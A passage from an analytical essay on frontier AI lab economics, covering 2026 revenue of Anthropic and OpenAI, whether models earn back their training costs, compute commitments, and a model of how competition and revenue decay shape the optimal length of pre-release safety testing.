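The result depends on firms competing over quantity. If two labs with identical models and plenty of chips compete on price instead, each gains by undercutting the other, so even two labs are enough to push the price down to $2. Amodei said that models aren't identical, because they differ in style and in the kinds of coding they do well, which makes them more distinct than cloud services. A shortage of chips would also keep prices up, because a lab gains little by undercutting a rival if it can't serve the customers it wins. Capacity does seem to have been tight in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing on short-term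 commitments that cost much more than multiyear ones. That protection should weaken as the data centers under construction open.

Both sides' favorite precedent is cloud computing, but they disagree about why it stayed profitable. Dubach points out that Amazon's cloud business has cut prices 134 times since 2006 and still posted a record operating margin of 39.5% in early 2025. He credits switching costs that accumulated over years, which he thinks a model can't build up. Amodei credits the high cost of entering the business, which models share. But a high cost of entry may not be enough to protect profits. Planes are expensive too, and by Dubach's figures the world's airlines kept 0.8% of their revenue as profit between 1945 and 2000.

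In the interview, Patel objected that a lab's margin depends on how much worse the alternatives are, so a lab that stopped training would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. He added that new techniques spread unusually fast between AI labs. Amodei didn't accept that profits require endless progress, but he said that if AI systems learn to build AI systems, anyone might be able to make a good one. He thought this would undermine every company's advantage, not just the labs'. Even if Amodei is entirely right that profits don't require endless progress, his argument applies to the industry as a whole. It doesn't protect a lab that falls behind the other two or three, so that lab has as much reason as ever to hurry.

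### The third quarter of 2026

In the third quarter, revenue growth slowed at Anthropic and sped up at OpenAI, the two largest sellers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%, after more than doubling in each of the two previous quarters. OpenAI's grew by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It had grown by only 18% in the second quarter, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*.

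| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic revenue | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic's share of the two | Anthropic's share of the two companies' added revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | 45% | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | 63% | 87% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | 63% | 62% |

The companies calculate revenue differently, so the direction of change is more reliable than the levels. On these numbers, OpenAI didn't regain any of the share it had lost in the spring, but it stopped losing more because it won a much larger part of the new spending. That doesn't look like a mass departure of customers.

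Seasonality is the weakest of the proposed explanations. Anthropic's filing mentions it, and summer holidays may well reduce the use of a product that people buy for work, but OpenAI's growth almost tripled over the same summer. The Irish Times also says that seasonal swings usually appear in mature businesses, not in companies growing this fast.

Saturation is a slightly better explanation. Claude Code produced Anthropic's surge early in the year, and neither Anthropic nor its rivals have found another use that has grown like coding. According to a calculation by the analyst Henry Blodget, reported in the same article, Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Anthropic also added less revenue in the third quarter than in the second, $5.4 billion against $6.8 billion, so its larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown. But the two companies together added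 about $8.7 billion in the third quarter, up from $7.9 billion in the second, so if any part of the market was saturated, it was the part that Anthropic had reached first.

Most explanations involve quality or price. Zvi blames relative quality. He writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and that Anthropic's data retention terms for Fable customers caused trouble. If he is right, releasing a new version isn't enough to keep customers. But Astra can explain only the end of the quarter, because OpenAI began rolling it out on 3 September, according to AFP.

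OpenAI cut prices earlier, making a flagship model 80% cheaper in July, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that the company has lowered prices on its latest models to win business customers from Anthropic. By its own adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations on $10 billion of revenue, so investors are paying for part of that competition. Lower prices and better models arrived together, and nobody has published customer-level data that could separate their effects.

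Anthropic also slowed its growth by banning customers who broke its policies. If those customers supplied 6% of nine-month revenue and stopped in mid-August, the ban cost Anthropic roughly $0.7 billion in the third quarter. Without it, growth would have been about 53%, and September's monthly growth would have been closer to 8%, not 4%. The mid-August date is a guess, and the effect is too small to explain most of the slowdown, but the slowest months partly reflect Anthropic's decision rather than its customers' choices.

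Anthropic tells investors that price cuts needn't reduce revenue. Its prospectus reports that quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132% after a price cut for a model launched in November 2025, and the quarterly totals match those rates. But the quarter after the cut, the first of 2026, also included a February surge that The Irish Times attributes to Claude Code. Lower token prices probably helped people run a coding tool that uses so many tokens, but the filing's comparison can't show how much of the growth they caused.

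Anthropic was also cutting prices in a market with a lot of unmet demand. When a task becomes 40% cheaper, as Anthropic says of one of its September models, customers must run about 1.7 times as many tasks for revenue to stay level. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, told AFP that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. But he was describing the whole market, and a single lab that cuts prices because its rivals have done so gets its share of the extra usage but no advantage over them.

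Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and named expensive short-term computing as a main cause. As far as the accounts show, the weak quarter did not come from a collapse in its margin on serving customers. The next figures will be a better test of the explanation based on model quality. Zvi expects an impressive fourth quarter because, in his view, Claude Opus 5.5 is now clearly the best model on sale. Anthropic had not disclosed its October revenue when it amended the filing on 2 November.

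## Does each model earn back what it cost to train?

Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 includes the cost of future models, so it doesn't show that the company's models lose money. A company can report a loss every year while each of its models makes a profit. Dario Amodei gave the best-known version of this argument in August 2025 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. The argument bears on whether labs must hurry to recover each model's cost, because a model that repays its cost several times over can still be profitable after a slow start.

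### Each model as its own company

In Amodei's example, a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the lab also spends $1 billion training a second model. The second model brings in $2 billion in 2025, while the lab is spending $10 billion on a third.

| Year | Spent on training the next model | Earned by the previous year's model | Company's result |
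|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million | – | –$100 million |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $200 million | –$800 million |
| 2025 | $10 billion | $2 billion | –$8 billion |

Both models that have reached the market earned twice what they cost, yet the company's loss grew 80-fold in two years. To see why, suppose the lab spends *C*(*t*) on training in year *t*, and each model earns *r* times its cost in the year after training. Then

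company's result in year *t* = *r* · *C*(*t* − 1) − *C*(*t*) = (*r* − *g*) · *C*(*t* − 1)

where *g* is the factor by which training spending grew that year. The company loses money whenever *g* is larger than *r*. In Amodei's example *r* is 2 and *g* is 10. If training spending had grown by only half each year, the same models would have made the company profitable.

Amodei described two ways for the pattern to end. Training runs might become so large that they can't grow further. The third model would then earn $20 billion while its successor cost another $10 billion, and the company would make $10 billion a year. Or models might stop improving, and the lab would have paid for a huge training run and got nothing for it. Amodei treated this as a one-time loss, after which the business would return to its earlier scale. But if the $10 billion model earned only the $2 billion that its predecessor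 did, that model would lose $8 billion. The example therefore shows that a lab's past models can be profitable while the lab loses money, but not whether the model now in training will be profitable.

In *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Dubach notes that the argument assumes each model earns about twice its training cost, and that customers will pay enough for each improvement to keep that ratio while costs rise tenfold. He thinks open-weight models threaten both assumptions. If an open-weight equivalent appears six months after a lab finishes a $10 billion model, the lab may never get the full year of high prices that the example depends on.

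Amodei also left the cost of inference out of the example. Including it can change the picture a great deal, though he suggested it wouldn't. At a gross margin of *m*, a model needs revenue of 1/*m* times its training cost to break even, so revenue of twice the training cost is enough only if the margin is at least 50%. In the first half of 2025, just before the podcast, Anthropic's margin was 12%, so a Claude model would have needed revenue of more than eight times its training cost. At the 85% margin of early 2026, it needed only about 1.2 times, so the example fits Anthropic much better now than when Amodei gave it.

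### The payback formula

The example gives every model exactly one year on sale, but a real model's revenue tails off. For a model with first-month revenue *R*, gross margin *m* and a half-life of *h* months,

lifetime gross profit = *mRh* / ln 2

The model repays its training cost *C* only if its half-life is longer than the break-even half-life

*h*\* = *C* · ln 2 / (*mR*)

When it is longer, the payback time is

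*T* = −(*h* / ln 2) · ln(1 − *h*\*/*h*)

The hypothetical $1 billion model described earlier made $150 million of gross profit in its first month, at a 60% margin, so its break-even half-life is 4.6 months.

| Half-life of revenue | Lifetime gross profit | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| No decay | No limit | 6.7 months |
| 12 months | $2.6 billion | 8.4 months |
| 6 months | $1.3 billion | 12.7 months |
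| 5 months | $1.08 billion | 18.6 months |
| 4 months | $0.87 billion | Never |

As a model's half-life shortens, its payback time rises slowly at first and then very fast. Shortening the half-life from twelve months to six adds about four months, and shortening it from six to five adds nearly six more. A lab whose model is near break-even therefore can't know in advance whether it will earn back its training cost, because no one can currently forecast a half-life to within a month. Estimates for Claude's older versions, for instance, range from four months to a year.

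Whether a model breaks even depends as much on its margin as on its half-life. The same model would need a half-life of 9.2 months to break even at a 30% margin, but 3.3 months at 85%.

The formula simplifies in a few ways. It assumes that sales peak in the first month, whereas most models take some time to reach all their customers, and it ignores the interest a lab could have earned on its money. It also holds the market still. If demand for AI doubles every *d* months and spreads evenly over all the models on sale, a model whose share of the market halves every *h* months has an effective half-life *h*′ given by

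1/*h*′ = 1/*h* − 1/*d*

If the market doubles every year, a four-month half-life becomes a six-month one, and the hypothetical model repays its training cost in just over a year instead of never. In practice, new customers mostly start on the newest version rather than spreading evenly across versions, so growth helps a model mainly while it is new.

### Which costs belong to a model

*C* is the hardest number in the formula to settle. A lab could count only the cost of the final training run that produced the released model. But it only knew how to do that run because of many smaller experiments, some of which failed, and because of the researchers who designed them. Drug companies face the same problem, since revenue from their successful medicines has to cover the cost of the failed ones.

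OpenAI's spending shows how much the choice of which costs to count matters. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis revised in March 2026, estimates that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025. Computing for research, including experiments as well as final training runs, made up $8.3 billion of this. Staff cost another $4.6 billion, assuming 60% of pay went to research. About $1 billion went on data, including payments to human experts, and the remaining $1 billion on other computing, offices and administration. Even counting all the research computing as training would leave out almost half of the total.

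Research also carries over from one model to the next. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, probably helped it build GPT-5, and work on GPT-5 probably helped with its successors. Any way of dividing these costs between models involves arbitrary choices. Over several years the division stops mattering, because the lab's total gross profit can be compared with its total costs. The full cost, including research, is the better measure of how much financial pressure a lab is under, since the lab can't stop paying for experiments and still produce a competitive model.

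### The estimate for GPT-5

OpenAI publishes no accounts for individual models, so Sevilla and colleagues counted all the company's revenue while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August 2025 until the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. OpenAI's monthly revenue had passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion at the end of the year, which gives about $6 billion for the four months.

They estimated the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 33% for the year, which on revenue of $13.1 billion implies that inference cost $8.8 billion. They assigned a share of this to the period in proportion to revenue and added some networking and server costs, for a total of a little over $4 billion. That left OpenAI with about $2 billion of gross profit, a margin of about 30%. After subtracting $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for marketing and $0.2 billion for administration,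 they found that it had roughly nothing left to pay for research. When they repeated the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, the gross margin fell between 25% and 45%, and the operating margin before research between −30% and 10%.

To estimate the cost of developing GPT-5, they counted all of OpenAI's research spending from 16 April, when it released o3, until it released GPT-5 in August. If research spending was growing 2.3-fold a year, about 35% of the 2025 total, or about $5 billion, fell in that period. By this count, GPT-5 earned back two-fifths of its cost before OpenAI replaced it.

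The estimate in effect compares OpenAI's total research spending in the spring and summer with its gross profit in the autumn, so it is only partly specific to GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues spread the year's serving costs in proportion to revenue, which makes the 30% margin close to OpenAI's average for 2025. The revenue also includes sales of older models such as GPT-4o, but the estimate leaves out the cost of researching those models.

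Even so, the shortfall remains under most changes to the method. OpenAI spent between 40% and 50% of its inference computing on people who used ChatGPT for free. If that counts as advertising, and only the cost of serving paying customers is subtracted, gross profit for the four months rises to almost $4 billion, still less than the $5 billion research bill. When Sevilla and colleagues included GPT-5.2, gross profit reached about $4 billion by early March 2026, but the research bill rose to more than $7 billion. They said another three months of sales might close the gap.

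GPT-5 could have repaid its $5 billion bill if it had lasted longer. At about $480 million of gross profit a month, that would take a little over ten months with no decay. If the profit decayed exponentially, its half-life would have to be a little over seven months or longer to break even. Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short run to competition, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the basic GPT-5 within three months. OpenAI reportedly developed GPT-5.2 in a "code red" effort to answer its competitors. Customers who then moved to GPT-5.2 still paid OpenAI, so the company kept earning income from GPT-5's research after GPT-5 stopped being its main model.

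An unprofitable model may still be worth building. Sevilla and colleagues point out that it attracts customers, shows investors that the lab is making progress, and contributes research to later models that may earn much more. They compare the labs with Uber, which accumulated $32.5 billion in losses over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. They also raise the possibility that a lab's research costs will keep rising as fast as its revenue, in which case the comparison fits less well. Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

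### Anthropic's accounts

In early 2026, Sevilla and colleagues thought other labs were plausibly in a similar position to OpenAI, and cited Anthropic's projected gross margin of about 40% for 2025. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection in December 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion for the year before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. The prospectus Anthropic published ten months later shows very different finances.

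| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | – |
| Research and development (estimate) | about $2 billion | about $9.7 billion | – |
| Operating result | –$2.1 billion | –$0.69 billion | –$0.57 billion |
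| Adjusted operating margin | – | about 10% | about 15% |

OnlyCFO calculated that counting half of Anthropic's research and development as a cost of sales would cut its gross margin for the first half of 2026 from 85% to 55.5%. That implies total research and development spending of about $9.7 billion, or 60% of revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that this spending had risen about fivefold in a year, which implies about $2 billion in the first half of 2025.

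OnlyCFO chose one half arbitrarily, to show how sensitive the margin is to the share of research and development counted as a cost of sales. If all of it counts, the margin falls to about 26%. How much should count depends on how much research Anthropic needs just to keep its current revenue, which Zhang and Zhang call the innovation tax. The rest is an investment in growth. Over 80% of revenue comes from versions less than six months old, so the necessary share is surely much higher than at an ordinary software company, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate it.

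Anthropic passes even the strictest version of the test. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was $13.9 billion, about 1.4 times its research and development spending in the same six months. That comparison counts the cost of developing the next models against the models on sale, which Amodei's example doesn't do. Compared with research spending from a year earlier, as in his example, the gross profit is about seven times as large. That ratio is too high, because the versions on sale in early 2026 also relied on research from late 2025. A fair ratio lies somewhere between the two.

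More directly, the disclosure about revenue by age implies that versions released between April and September earned at least $13.6 billion in the third quarter. Even if the gross margin had dropped to 70% by then, they would have produced about $9.5 billion of gross profit that quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all research and development in the first half of the year. Some of their cost fell outside those six months, including part of any pre-training they share with older versions, but they also had sales before the third quarter and more to come after it.

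The payback formula gives a similar answer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $2.3 billion of gross profit a month. If profit started at that level and halved every 2.9 months, it would eventually total just enough to cover a $9.7 billion research bill. Even the most pessimistic estimate of the half-life for Claude's older versions is longer than that.

Some of the 85% margin may be temporary. Anthropic had too little computing capacity to meet demand, and Tom's Hardware notes that this shortage, along with efficiency, may have held down the cost of serving customers. Anthropic warns that margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support. Price cuts also reduce the margin, and Anthropic estimated that they lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

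The margin also depends on how Anthropic divides its shared pool of computing between customers and research. Moving $1 billion from one to the other would change the first-half margin by about six points, but it wouldn't change the surplus of about $4.2 billion left after both costs. That surplus is firmer evidence than the margin, although fees to cloud companies, marketing, administration and other costs together exceeded it.

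In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Sacra cautions that this ratio isn't a gross margin, because the spending includes research as well as serving customers. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter, but the loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches charitable donations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, up from $974 million in the second quarter. Its adjusted operating margin, which also leaves out employees' stock pay, fell from 19% to 15%, and Anthropic attributes the drop mainly to expensive short-term computing. On that measure, sales still covered the cost of research, but with a smaller share of revenue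 left over.

### Why OpenAI looks different

By the figures Sevilla and colleagues use, OpenAI made about $4.3 billion in gross profit in 2025 and spent about $15 billion on research and development. A year's delay between research and sales, as in Amodei's example, doesn't fully explain the gap. If the company's research spending grew 2.3-fold in 2025, as they assume, it was about $6.5 billion in 2024, which is still more than the 2025 gross profit.

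The two labs define the cost of serving customers differently, which exaggerates the difference between their margins. OpenAI's 33% for 2025 includes the cost of free users, while Anthropic's 85% for the first half of 2026 excludes it. Anthropic's margin would have been at least 81% with free users included, and OpenAI's about 66% without them. The figures also cover different periods, and in the first half of 2025 Anthropic had the lower margin. OpenAI's margin was 40% in 2024. It fell in 2025 as inference costs quadrupled to $8.4 billion, according to Dubach.

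Estimates of OpenAI's 2024 finances also differ. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it broke even before research and stock pay. In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, Ed Zitron argues that it would have lost $2.2 billion even without training costs, and gives a gross margin of 10%. Both used reporting by The Information, so they probably disagree about which costs count as running the business. If Zitron is right, Amodei's argument failed for OpenAI in 2024 whatever its models cost to train, because revenue didn't cover operating costs.

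Less is known about OpenAI's results in 2026. TensorFeed (2026), an AI news site, puts OpenAI's first-quarter loss at $1.22 for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, by the company's own adjusted measure, the loss was about $1.09 per dollar. The two figures may be defined differently, and neither separates research spending from the cost of serving customers. Still, the losses are too large to assume that OpenAI's models now earn back their training costs as Anthropic's do.

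### Buying computing before the revenue arrives

Labs commit to much of their spending long before they know what a model will earn. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's explanation of the problem. A data center takes one to two years to build or reserve, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, to what he estimated then would be about $10 billion for 2026. If that growth continued, annual revenue could pass $1 trillion by the time new capacity was ready, so in theory the company could commit to spending about that much. But it would still owe the money if revenue fell short.

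CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed contracts worth about $895 billion by early November, almost all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. This is slightly more than the $67.8 billion Anthropic would take in over the same period if quarterly revenue stayed at its third-quarter level.

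Anthropic could avoid some of the spending. It can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. It can leave most of its other large contracts, including those with Google and Amazon, only if the supplier fails to deliver. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity is in place. Understanding AI concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup what it has committed to spend.

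Revenue has so far grown fast enough. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that computing spending rises about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue rose much faster than its costs, reaching 13 times the year-earlier figure in the first nine months of 2026. But revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and a year at that rate would multiply it by only about 4.7. Revenue would then grow only slightly faster than spending, and the margin would improve little. If growth slowed further, Anthropic could reach the unhappy ending Amodei describes even though each of its past models had made a profit.

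The argument that models' rapid loss of value shortens safety testing assumes that a lab has to recover each model's cost from that model's own sales. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fits that assumption well. OpenAI's models probably haven't repaid their full costs, and investors have covered the difference. Anthropic's recent models seem to have repaid theirs quickly, and at the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice what its contracts require it to pay over the following year. It needs income mainly for the much larger bills due after that, which it can pay only if revenue keeps growing.

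## What does a month of extra testing cost a lab?

A lab loses money when it holds back a finished model, even if it has already repaid its training costs. The loss depends on how much the model would have earned during the wait, and on whether waiting shortens the period in which it earns money or only postpones it. The calculations below follow one hypothetical lab that chooses a release date while its rivals' plans stay fixed, so they don't cover races in which labs react to each other. Most of the inputs are invented, so the results show how these factors combine but don't estimate any real lab's losses.

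### Losing revenue or postponing it

Suppose that rivals set the pace. A finished model could earn $250 million a month if the lab released it today, and that figure halves every *h* months whether or not the model is on sale, because competitors keep improving. A lab that waits *T* months loses this share of the model's lifetime revenue:

share lost = 1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)

A one-month delay costs a lab roughly what the model would have earned in its first month, whatever the half-life. That loss is 10.9% of lifetime revenue if the half-life is six months, and 2.8% if it is two years. Because the dollar loss is about the same, a short half-life is a weaker reason to hurry than the percentages suggest.

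| Half-life | Monthly revenue at release | Lifetime revenue | Lost in a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $250 million | $2.16 billion | $236 million |
| Two years, same lifetime revenue | $62 million | $2.16 billion | $61 million |
| Two years, same revenue at release | $250 million | $8.66 billion | $246 million |

If a short-lived model and a long-lived one each earn $2.16 billion in total, a month's delay costs the lab nearly four times as much for the short-lived model, because it earns the money in less time. But if both start at $250 million a month, the delay costs slightly more for the long-lived one. A short life therefore raises the cost of delay only if the model earns the same total in fewer months. If the model simply earns less, the lab will struggle to repay its training costs but has no extra reason to release it a month earlier.

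Waiting costs far less if the decay begins at release. The model then earns the same amounts one month later, and the lab loses only the interest. At 10% a year, that is about $17 million on lifetime revenue of $2.16 billion. The part of the decay caused by rivals who distill the model works this way. Real models probably lose value both ways. If a share *c* of the decay follows the calendar and the rest starts at release, then

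share lost = 1 − 2^(−*cT*/*h*)

With a six-month half-life and *c* at one half, a month's delay costs 5.6% of lifetime revenue, or about $121 million.

### What the old model earns in the meantime

A lab that delays a new model usually still has an old one on sale. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from an innovation than a firm in a competitive market would, partly because the innovation replaces some of the profit the monopolist already earns. Economists later named this the replacement effect, as the Minneapolis Fed notes. If the new model would earn $250 million a month and the old one would earn $150 million without it, a month's delay costs about $100 million.

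OpenAI's GPT-5 gives a rough idea of what a month's delay can cost. While it was the company's main model, revenue averaged about $1.5 billion a month, up from about $1 billion in July 2025 and rising to $1.7 billion by December. If a month's delay had held revenue at the July level and pushed all later growth back by a month, OpenAI would have lost about $0.7 billion by the end of December, less than half of an average month's revenue with GPT-5. Even that estimate assumes GPT-5 caused all the growth.

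On the other hand, subtracting the full $150 million assumes that none of the lab's customers would have left for a rival during the extra month. If half of them were about to leave, the lab could subtract only about $75 million. Cozzi (2007), in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D*, showed that the replacement effect can disappear under competition. If rivals are going to make a firm's old product obsolete anyway, the firm's own research doesn't change when that happens, so the old profit is no reason to hold back. Cozzi was explaining why established firms invest in research, but the same logic applies to release dates.

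The large share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from recent versions also doesn't show what a delay would have cost, because many of those customers would have kept paying for the previous version.

### The best length of delay

Testing is worth the wait if it reduces the harm the model will do. Let *H* be the harm the lab expects to suffer if it releases the model now, such as a 5% chance of a $10 billion loss from lawsuits, lost customers and a forced withdrawal, which comes to $500 million. Suppose testing finds and fixes problems so that the remaining expected harm falls at a rate *k* a month. At *k* = 1, a month of testing removes 63% of it. Let *R* be monthly revenue at release and *d* the rate at which it decays by the calendar, which is 0.693 divided by the half-life. The total cost of waiting *T* months is

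cost = (*R*/*d*)(1 − e^(−*dT*)) + *H*e^(−*kT*)

The first term is lost revenue, and the second is the harm that testing hasn't yet removed. The lab should keep testing until another day costs as much revenue as it saves in harm, which happens when *R*e^(−*dT*) = *kH*e^(−*kT*). Solving for *T* gives the best delay:

*T*\* = ln(*kH*/*R*) / (*k* − *d*)

The formula holds when *k* is greater than *d*, though if *kH* is less than *R*, the lab does best to release at once. When *k* is less than *d*, testing removes harm more slowly than the model loses revenue. The lab then does best to release at once if *H* is less than the model's lifetime revenue, and not to release at all if *H* is greater.

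If *H* is $500 million, *k* is 1 and lifetime revenue is $2.16 billion, the best delay is about 24 days for a model with a six-month half-life and 65 days for one with a two-year half-life. This is the strongest case for the claim that fast loss of value shortens testing, but it assumes that both models earn the same lifetime revenue. If both instead start at $250 million a month, the best delay for the two-year model is about 22 days, slightly shorter than the six-month model's 24.

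If tests remove harm half as fast, the lab with the two-year model should test for longer, about 90 days, but the lab with the six-month model should do no extra testing, because even the first day saves no more than it costs. Faster tests can therefore make a lab with a fast-decaying model willing to wait when it otherwise wouldn't.

The formula uses revenue, but a lab that holds back a model also avoids the cost of serving its customers. Counting only gross profit, at a 60% margin, lengthens the short-lived model's best delay to 41 days. The replacement effect lengthens it too, because *R* should include only what the new model adds.

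### Harm to others and delays to the next model

So far the lab has weighed only the harm it would suffer itself, but much of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares ways of releasing models that both attackers and defenders can use. He writes a private lab's objective as its profit minus *χ* times the harm, where *χ* is the share of the harm that the lab takes into account. Putting that share into the formula, with *H* now standing for everyone's harm, gives

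*T*\* = ln(*χkH*/*R*) / (*k* − *d*)

Each time *χ* halves, the best delay falls by about 24 days for a model with a six-month half-life and about 22 days for one with a two-year half-life. If the lab's $500 million is a tenth of the total harm, counting all $5 billion would raise the best delay for the model with the six-month half-life from about 24 days to about 103. That calculation should also include what users lose by waiting, which would shorten the delay.

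Commey also points out that holding a model back protects people only until those who would misuse it get an equivalent elsewhere. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers take about a year on average to get one, through theft, distillation or a competitor's release. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in early 2026. If attackers use those, holding a model back protects people for much less time.

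A late model can also hold up the next one. This happens if the same staff work on both, or if testing uses chips that the next training run needs. Suppose a fraction *φ* of each delay passes on to the following model, and each model earns about the same. The cost of a short delay is then larger by a factor of

1 + *φ* + *φ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

If a third of each delay carries over to the next model, each day of waiting costs the lab 50% more than if none did. If the whole delay carries over, the lab falls permanently behind. A separate testing team with its own chips would keep *φ*, the share that carries over, near zero. Rushing a release can also delay the next model if staff have to stop work on it to repair the one they released.

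| Assumption changed | Best delay, six-month half-life | Best delay, two-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| None (lifetime revenue of $2.16 billion) | 24 days | 65 days |
| Count gross profit at a 60% margin | 41 days | 81 days |
| Old model would earn 60% as much as the new one | 55 days | 94 days |
| Tests remove harm half as fast | 0 days | 90 days |
| Lab bears half of the $500 million harm | 0 days | 43 days |
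| A third of each delay passes on to the next model | 10 days | 52 days |

Most of these changes move the best delay by weeks, as much as a large change in half-life does. A lab's estimate of *H* is also likely to be very uncertain, since it depends on the chance of rare disasters. Doubling *H* adds about 24 days to the best delay for the short-lived model.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use a similar trade-off to calculate the best delay for models that are good at finding software flaws. In their game, the lab gives a new model to defenders first and chooses how many weeks to keep it from attackers. The lab's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed cost for each week it withholds the model. The best delay gets shorter in steps as the weekly cost rises, and it is longer when the new model is a bigger advance on the old one.

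For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues find a best wait of 24 weeks when two flaws are at stake and 12 weeks when one is. These waits are much longer than the delays in the table, partly because the lab in their model cares about all the harm to defenders. They also had to assume the delay cost, which they couldn't observe. After trying a range of values, they chose a twentieth of the damage that a fully exposed exploit does in a week, a value at which the best wait was neither zero nor the maximum. Their results support giving defenders early access, but don't show how long a real lab would find it profitable to wait.

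### The fear of being beaten

Smoothly decaying revenue is a simplification. A lab is more likely to worry about the day a rival releases something better. Both can give the same expected revenue. If a rival has a 10.9% chance each month of taking all the revenue a model has left, for example, expected revenue has a half-life of six months. The simple formula still leaves out how the rival behaves, which may depend on what it expects the lab to do.

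Scientists also have to choose between improving their work and publishing before someone else does. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) models two researchers who each make a breakthrough at a random time, in secret, and then decide how long to develop it. Waiting improves the work but gives the other researcher time to publish first. Each keeps working as long as the percentage growth in the result's value exceeds the chance of being beaten over the same period. If another month would add 5% to the value but carries a 10% chance of being beaten, the researcher should publish now.

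Researchers who find ideas faster spend less time on each one, because a rival is more likely to be close behind. If they instead get better at developing ideas, they spend longer on each, because every extra month adds more value. By analogy, tools that speed up model building would shorten testing, while tools that find more problems per week would lengthen it.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider researchers of unequal ability. The faster one spends longer on each idea because the slower one is less likely to catch up, while the slower one hurries. If the gap widens, the slower researcher's work always gets worse. This suggests that trailing labs would have the most reason to cut testing if releasing second brought them little reward, as Bobtcheff and colleagues assume for publishing second. But a lab that releases second can still sell its model.

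Evidence that competition lowers quality comes from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The public Protein Data Bank holds their results, with scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race between teams. A structure typically took 1.8 years, but teams finished the more promising ones about two and a half months sooner, with quality scores about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

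Adjusting for the size and complexity of proteins reduced the quality gap by only about 10%, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to promising proteins being harder to work on. Hill and Stein also studied structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map many proteins and care less about publishing first. The quality of their work fell less as proteins became more promising, as the theory predicts. Faster work isn't always worse, since these groups also finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely write papers.

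Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined that another team was almost certainly working on a similar project expected to finish in 11 months, while those who imagined no rival expected to take 17. The group with a rival scored only 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they would run before submitting. Thousands of scientists in other fields gave broadly similar answers. If labs behave the same way, competition could lead them to release models much earlier, with most of the time saved coming from work other than testing. Hill and Stein acknowledge that respondents may have been reluctant to admit they would skip checks.

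These scientists hurried even though losing the race wasn't a disaster. An earlier study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though the winners got more attention. So a race can make people rush even without an all-or-nothing prize.

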